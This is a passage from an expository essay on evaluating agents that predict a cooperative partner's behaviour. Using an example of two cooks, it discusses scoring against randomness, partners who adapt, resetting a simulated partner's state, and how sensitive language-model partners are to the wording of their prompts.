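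(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is unavoidable. With Ben, Ana would average 0.16 if she said 80%, 0.20 if she said 100% and 0.25 if she said 50%. Mayne and colleagues made a similar allowance for randomness. For one Qwen model, explanations provided 35.6% of the maximum improvement, but a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer could have achieved only 77.8%.

The test may also change the partner. Once Ana has gone to the stove, Ben may expect her to do it again. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that people adapt to an agent while it adapts to them. In its version of Overcooked, two partners have to agree on one of three recipes without talking, and they may never do so if each keeps switching to the other's last choice.

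With a simulated partner, the evaluator can restore the saved state, including the partner's memory, before every trial. Ana's questions are then always about Ben as he was when the state was saved. The evaluator could separately ask her how he would respond the second time, to test whether she understands how he learns. An evaluator can't restore a person's earlier state, so they could try the situation only once with each person before the experience might change the result.

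Language-model partners add another difficulty because their behaviour can depend on wording that seems unimportant. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that have to share a cost to avoid a collective loss. It warns that a prompt giving both the group's target and the number of rounds may suggest an equal split. An agent that only does this division will look cooperative, even if it does not respond to the other agents. The same model might behave quite differently if the prompt left out the number of rounds.

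The evaluator should therefore treat the partner's exact instructions as part of the situation, and record the partner's behaviour under several wordings chosen in advance. A prediction that holds for only one wording is of limited use to an agent that can't see its partner's prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) edits a model's prompt and checks how its behaviour changes. The same method could supply verified answers for language-model partners.

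Matching two such partners would still be hard. The evaluator could give the same model different private instructions about leaving the stove, but those instructions might also affect how it cooks on an ordinary shift. Scripted partners avoid this problem and are probably the best place to start. However, an agent that understands scripts may not do as well with partners whose behaviour is harder to summarise.
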